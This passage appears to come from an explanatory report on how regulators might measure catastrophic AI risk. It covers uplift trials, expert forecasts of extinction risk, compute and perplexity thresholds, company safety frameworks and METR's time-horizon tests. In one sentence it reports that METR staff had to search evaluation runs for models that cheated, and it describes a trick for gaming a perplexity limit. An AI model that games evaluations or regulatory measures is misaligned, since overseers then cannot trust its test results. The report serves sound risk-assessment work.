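The two results are compatible, because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing the work. But a regulator who treated both as measures of "biological uplift" would get a fourfold increase from one and no clear increase from the other. The participants' skill at using AI also affected the results. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, and in the laboratory 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who learn to use the same models better might get more help from them.

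### From a trial to the probability of a catastrophe

An uplift trial provides evidence about only one term in the formula for expected harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The trial can't show how many people would try, because the researchers asked everyone in both groups to attempt the tasks. It would therefore miss any effect of AI on the number of attempts. It also doesn't show how much harm a success would do.

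Even for the chance of success, the trial gives only a ratio, not a baseline. If an unaided attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, multiplying that chance by 1.42 adds 0.42 in a million. If the unaided chance is one in a thousand, the same ratio adds 0.42 in a thousand. The internet group's 6.6% success rate can't serve as the baseline, because participants did separate tasks in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. Measuring the baseline directly would be impractical if it is very low. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to expect a single success among those without AI.

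A measure of risk also depends on who the attackers are assumed to be. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), stresses that it directly addressed only one threat, novices using AI for laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Teams of experts working on new weapons are another threat. Trials with experts would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no established protocol for judging novel research.

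The post says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. They also go out of date quickly. Developers launched four new frontier models while this trial was running, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Still, most experts and forecasters had expected a larger effect, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result. The result is therefore useful, but nobody can convert it into a probability of catastrophe without making assumptions about everything the trial left out.

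### Missing science or poor practice?

Three reviews from 2026 help separate what researchers don't know how to do from what companies and governments have failed to do. Ziosi and colleagues, in a project hosted by the University of Oxford, went through each stage of risk management and labelled the unsolved problems by type. The *International AI Safety Report* surveys the evidence and has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The Singapore Consensus, for which Casper and Mindermann were lead writers, sets out research priorities following a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray contributed to all three reviews, so they are not independent assessments.

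Three sources treat model testing as an immature science. Ziosi and colleagues find no consensus on how to make tests valid and repeatable for fast-changing models, how to infer real-world effects from test results, or how to build risk models that cover enough scenarios and the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds little evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. Casper and Mindermann describe assessing loss of control as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, although researchers have begun to measure some of the abilities that loss of control would require.

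The Singapore Consensus says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. For image-based sexual abuse, it considers the science fairly mature and blames a lack of standardisation and adoption. Structured risk analysis is routine in nuclear safety and aviation but not yet in AI. Ziosi and colleagues also class inconsistent baselines for marginal risk as a failure of implementation. Companies could choose a common baseline without any scientific breakthrough.

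Only three of the ten challenges in the *International AI Safety Report* are gaps in scientific understanding. The others concern market pressures, the design of institutions and information that companies keep to themselves. The report points out that even if researchers closed the scientific gaps, developers would still know things about their models that policymakers don't. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

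Ziosi and colleagues use a third label for problems that don't fit established risk management. They apply it to events with no precedent and to the task of combining different kinds of harm. They list 11 problems under risk analysis, the stage of estimating likelihood and severity, and attribute five to a lack of scientific consensus, four to poor fit with established risk management and two to implementation. They list ten problems under planning, which includes deciding how much risk to accept, and attribute none of them to a lack of scientific consensus.

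These labels are judgments, and the categories overlap. For example, testing is partly a scientific problem, but the science would probably advance faster if companies gave outside researchers more access. Leading developers have internal models that are more capable than the public ones, and independent researchers can't study them because they can't use them.

### Which obstacles could more data remove?

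Testing would benefit most from more data. METR's post proposes a series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are good predictors. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for the industry, but it took four people more than a year to set up and run. Repeated trials with similar tasks would show whether uplift is growing and could lead to an agreed measure of ability. However, the proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem, which would be too late for a model with downloadable weights.

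Companies already hold much of the data on how people use their models, but they disclose little about where the models are in use, what people do with them or what harm results. Ziosi and colleagues want developers and others to link records of all three. Such records could replace some guesses about the number of attempted cyberattacks with counts. They would not cover criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers, and would need constant updating as attackers and defenders changed their methods.

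Waiting for data on the rarest disasters will not work, as the 30,000-year calculation shows. Near misses and trials can help only with individual steps. New incidents will add scenarios to the list, but they will never show that the list is complete.

Data can't determine how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death, or how either compares with a loss of control. A government could decide how to weigh these harms against each other, or set a separate limit for each. Either would give regulators a standard, but people who accepted all the evidence could still reasonably object to it.

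## Can expert probability estimates fill the gap?

Regulators have no AI catastrophes to count, but they can ask specialists how likely one is. Three methods are common. In a survey, many people answer the same questions once. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities, explain and debate them, and revise them over several rounds, with prizes for doing well. A Delphi study also has several rounds, but participants are anonymous so that they don't defer to the most senior person. After each round, the organisers show them the group's answers and reasons so that they can correct misunderstandings.

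### Surveying AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 participants. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was the same but covered only the next 100 years. The third covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

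In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered the first version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very high probabilities. The gap was wider on the forecasting website Metaculus. When 44 people had answered its question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. A calculation of expected harm would normally use the mean, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot. A median of 5%, however, stays the same whether the more worried half say 6% or 60%.

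The result also depends on who answers. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience answered a slightly reworded version of the first question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who attend an evening on AI extinction are probably more worried than most.

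Even a representative survey of AI researchers might be asking the wrong people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on attackers, hospitals and governments, which machine-learning researchers don't usually study.

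### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They worked through 172 questions and wrote out their reasoning.

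Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for the long-range questions the Institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if careful thought leads people towards the truth, the best way to guess what other careful people will say is to think carefully yourself.

In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Among the experts, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor cite these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They regard the tournament as the best exercise of its kind but still reject its estimates.

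Months of argument did little to reduce the participants' disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions about a future too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

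Some of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Readers raised both points in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They also pointed to a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage. An Institute employee replied that this effect was probably weaker among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but the AI experts' median was only about eight times the superforecasters', so even a tenfold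 effect would exceed the gap between the two groups.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Over many questions, one can also check a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events they called 10% likely happened about one time in ten.

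By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. On that question alone, their Brier scores (lower is better) would be about 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

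The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat an algorithm that extended current trends.

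The most important result for a regulator is that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk, so the accuracy scores can't be used to decide whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

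### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 24 AI risks. The researchers recruited panellists through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, a public form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the two channels they could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The final panel had 272 members from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company.

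The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. In later rounds they saw the group's answers and comments and could change their own.

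They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" meant that governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" meant that they made cost-effective efforts. These are the mean probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Panellists with expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
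|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, they still put five above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

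These figures depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. An outcome qualifies if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a "total surveillance state" or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. At $5 million per death, the same loss would be equivalent to 20,000 deaths. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers all of these outcomes, so the chance of an attack that kills a million people can't be worked out from the published figures.

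One also can't combine the probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers is more a cause of other risks than a separate kind of harm. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't hold for overlapping risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it.

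The panel did not converge on these numbers. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophe. For other questions, such as who is responsible for each risk, they defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median, but they did not apply such a test to severity. The intervals in the table show how uncertain the panel's average is, not how widely its members' estimates varied.

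The forecasts from the 2022 tournament were far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. However, the Metaculus question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so the agreement is weak support for their estimates of the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

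The study's co-authors, many of whom were on the panel, include Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray and Marta Ziosi, who also worked on the 2026 reviews of AI risk management, so agreement between the panel and those reviews is not independent confirmation.

### Are such numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works here.

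One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events in the past, as a car insurer does with accidents. The insurer's choice of which drivers count as similar might change its estimate by 20%, but extinction by AI has no comparable past events. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

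Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to deduce it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. There is no similar theory of technological progress and government.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better score under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

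Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. In principle, a simpler test could detect exaggeration of rare risks with even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because that result would have only a 5% chance if they were right. But nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble AI extinction, and skill at predicting rare bank failures or earthquakes might not carry over.

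Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. But participants in the tournament underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, whose lower risk estimates Narayanan and Kapoor consider more credible, underestimated it more. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, though it doesn't show that they underestimated the danger, since faster progress need not cause more harm.

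The argument about past events is strongest for extinction and weaker for some of the harms in the Delphi study. Cybercrime already causes more than $10 billion of damage a year, so experts have some basis for estimating the chance of a much larger loss, but they have almost no basis for estimating the chance of loss of control.

Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus and helped write up the tournament, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. Probabilities make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately, and governments can use them alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects as long as the outcome is clear enough to score.

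Another reply is that every decision implies a probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $50 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower, even if no one writes the number down. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgment about an event with no precedent.

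They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is reasonable for a ban on releasing open models, which would impose large and certain burdens on people who may reject the forecast, but less convincing for precautions that burden people little. A reader of the essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high.

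Probability estimates can also show where people disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the tournament, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics looked for short-term questions whose answers might narrow their disagreement. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and one of the best questions they found would close the gap by only about one point. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about this century, so waiting a few years for more evidence may not settle it.

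### Ranking risks and licensing models

Expert estimates can help a government decide which risks to study first. The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this, as long as their order is roughly right. The Delphi study offers a partial check on the order, because all 272 panellists also chose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities were in the top five both in these choices and in the ranking from the estimates, which is a fair reason to fund research on them.

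The exact order of the ranking deserves little weight. The top five risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and different specialists rated each one. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the panel's concerns but twentieth by severity. The study also didn't assess which risks would be easiest to reduce. A government with a limited budget might do more good by tackling a smaller risk that it knows how to reduce.

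Asking experts the same questions repeatedly would show whether their opinions are changing. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI roughly every month. A sudden rise in their estimates would give a regulator good reason to investigate, even if nobody trusted the exact figures.

The estimates are much less useful for deciding whether to license a particular model. The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers every AI system worldwide over five years. The figure is the same for a powerful model that anyone can download and a weaker one behind strict safeguards, and there is no sensible way to divide it between them.

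A regulator could convene a new panel for each model, but the Delphi study took three months, which is a long time to delay a release. The panellists would also need access to confidential test results. Experts might do better with narrow questions, such as how likely a novice is to complete one step of an attack, but someone would then have to combine the answers in a risk model.

Even a fast and well-informed panel would leave the regulator with a difficult choice. Suppose the law prohibits any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the specialists and superforecasters are as far apart as they were in 2022, at 3% and 0.38%. The developer would get its licence only if the regulator believed the superforecasters. The company could reasonably ask a court why one group was more credible than the other, and the regulator would have no track record to cite.

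## Can training compute or capability tests stand in for risk?

A regulator who can't choose between risk estimates of 3% and 0.38% might prefer to regulate something easier to observe. The EU and California have set thresholds based on training compute, while AI companies have mostly based theirs on what a model can do. Both measures are proxies for risk, so their usefulness depends on how closely they track it.

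### Counting operations

To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. This gives a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

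For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the total is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, according to Heim and Koessler. This training run would therefore require about 48,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week.

The model's training compute is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above the threshold, although 13% more text is unlikely to make it noticeably more dangerous.

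The approximation covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that this later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. An extra 14% would bring the invented model to 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold.

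A recital in the AI Act suggests counting the compute used in all stages of training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate the total each time. They also thought the counting method mattered little while training compute was growing fourfold a year. But reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, so leaving it out is now harder to justify.

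### The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ lines

The developer of a model above the EU's training-compute threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The higher line, 10²⁶, comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted the same number. At fourfold growth each year, the compute used in the largest training runs rises from the lower line to the higher one in about 20 months.

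Heim and Koessler acknowledge that nobody knows how much risk comes with a given amount of compute. A compute threshold may therefore be so low that it covers many harmless models, or so high that it misses dangerous ones.

### The case for compute as a filter

Even so, Heim and Koessler consider compute the best available way to decide which models to examine. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Better prediction tends to come with better capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. More people will also rely on it, so a failure affects more of them. Each step is only a tendency, and they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

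The practical advantages of compute are stronger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. And a developer who evades the threshold by using less compute will usually end up with a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some precautions, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Tests of the model would then determine which safeguards it needs.

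### Getting more from each operation

The point about evasion assumes that training methods stay the same, which Guha and colleagues already doubted in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and less than the EU threshold after about 15 months. Heim and Koessler expected such changes to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust their thresholds.

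In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress. Outsiders can check training compute if they have the records, but Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

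A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss most of a leading developer's new models. This is a serious problem even for a first filter, which is meant to ensure that somebody looks at the most capable models. In an online discussion of the disclosure, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) argued that it was also bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. Another participant replied that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, a regulator would at least know about the developer and could ask about its other models. The disclosure also doesn't show that any of these models fell below the EU's lower threshold.

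The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, may soon cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising it would spare the developers of middling models paperwork but exempt more of the efficient models, while lowering it would have the opposite effects.

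One alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. If training methods became six times more efficient in a year, 5 × 10²⁵ operations using this year's methods would count as 3 × 10²⁶ using last year's. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their most efficient methods secret.

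### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead of compute. Loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. It reflects both the amount of compute and how well the developer used it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

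OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Scores on capability tests did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers don't agree on why.

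Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and the test settings varied. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may create its own safety problems.

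Developers could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, because they want to slow AI progress and think companies could improve a crude standard over time. A regulator deciding whether to license one model would need a more specific measure, since two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses.

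### What companies agreed to in Seoul

A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability, so a developer has to test each new model for that ability to apply it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack.

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks with such thresholds in September 2023. The sixteen companies at the Seoul summit committed to publishing a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

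Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a safety framework as a measuring instrument that turns test results into a level of risk. It is valid if the levels reflect the actual danger, and reliable if different assessors put the same model on the same level. Kasirzadeh studied the first version of Anthropic's framework, whose levels are loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A model on level 3 is supposed to be more dangerous than one on level 2, but the framework doesn't specify how much more dangerous.

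### Three thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

METR's compilation makes it possible to compare how three leading companies defined their first threshold for these weapons, as the frameworks stood in December 2025:

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
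| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Amount of help | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a threat | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with | No baseline in the definition | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

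The definitions cover different people. A rich cult with no scientists could count toward Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds if a model taught its members enough, but it may have too much money to count toward Google DeepMind's. An experienced virologist with little money fits Google DeepMind's description but is too skilled for the other two.

They also require different results. A model that helps a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use fixed baselines, so a gradual rise still shows up in the comparison. The two baselines are probably similar in practice because few people used generative AI in 2021.

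None of the definitions gives a figure for the amount of help, so two assessors could both read the framework correctly and still disagree about whether the estimated 1.42-fold gain in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is "meaningful."

The thresholds differ more at higher levels. Anthropic's next threshold covers models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. OpenAI's covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process without a person when connected to laboratory equipment. A model might reach either threshold without reaching the other.

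If Anthropic says a model has crossed its threshold and Google DeepMind says its own model has not, a regulator can't conclude that Anthropic's model is more dangerous, because Anthropic may just have a stricter definition or more cautious assessors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable tiers of risk, but each company still defines its own. Anterola and colleagues have tried to make these definitions comparable by converting the companies' wording into expected harm.

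METR notes that the xAI and Magic frameworks rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easier for outsiders to check. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it considers them more flexible while the science is young. That is a fair reason to avoid committing to a bad number, but flexibility also makes it easier for a company to decide that a valuable product falls below the threshold.

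### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems have to reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

Saturation matters because safety arguments often depend on a model failing a test. If a model can't break into a simple practice network, it almost certainly can't break into a well-defended hospital. Once it succeeds on the practice network, testers need a harder test to judge whether it could break into the hospital. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces the problem by combining many benchmarks into a single scale that remains usable after one of them saturates. But as with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the scale, so a ten-point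 gain near the top may not represent the same improvement as one lower down.

METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is an attempt to measure capability in a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model try each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

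METR's result measures the difficulty of the tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The result also doesn't translate directly to performance in a real job, because the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed on them lack a regular employee's background knowledge.

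A 50% success rate also has no special connection with danger. A criminal who can retry may need a much lower rate. With a 5% chance each time, 60 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But attempts on the same task are rarely independent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying would have helped only with the rest.

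By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks twice as long as the best model can handle will be too easy in under four months.

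The full title of the update adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is the time it takes to compare models with people. To calibrate a 27-hour task, METR needs skilled people who will each spend more than three working days on it, and some of them will fail. Checking the models' work is also slow. Even with the earlier tasks, an evaluation took at least one to two weeks, partly because staff had to look for runs in which the model had cheated.

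Open-ended work is harder still, because there may be no answer to check against. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks depend on human judges, so they are expensive to repeat, and the judges may disagree. Yet a regulator who looked only at automatically scored tasks could overestimate what a model can do in a laboratory or a company.

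### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

A model's contribution to AI research is especially difficult to measure. The harm would be indirect, because AI could help a company build more dangerous models faster than people can develop safeguards for them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies if the company either observes or expects it.

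Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

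METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in *Claude Opus 4.6*, approving of the release but warning that Anthropic's assessment process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

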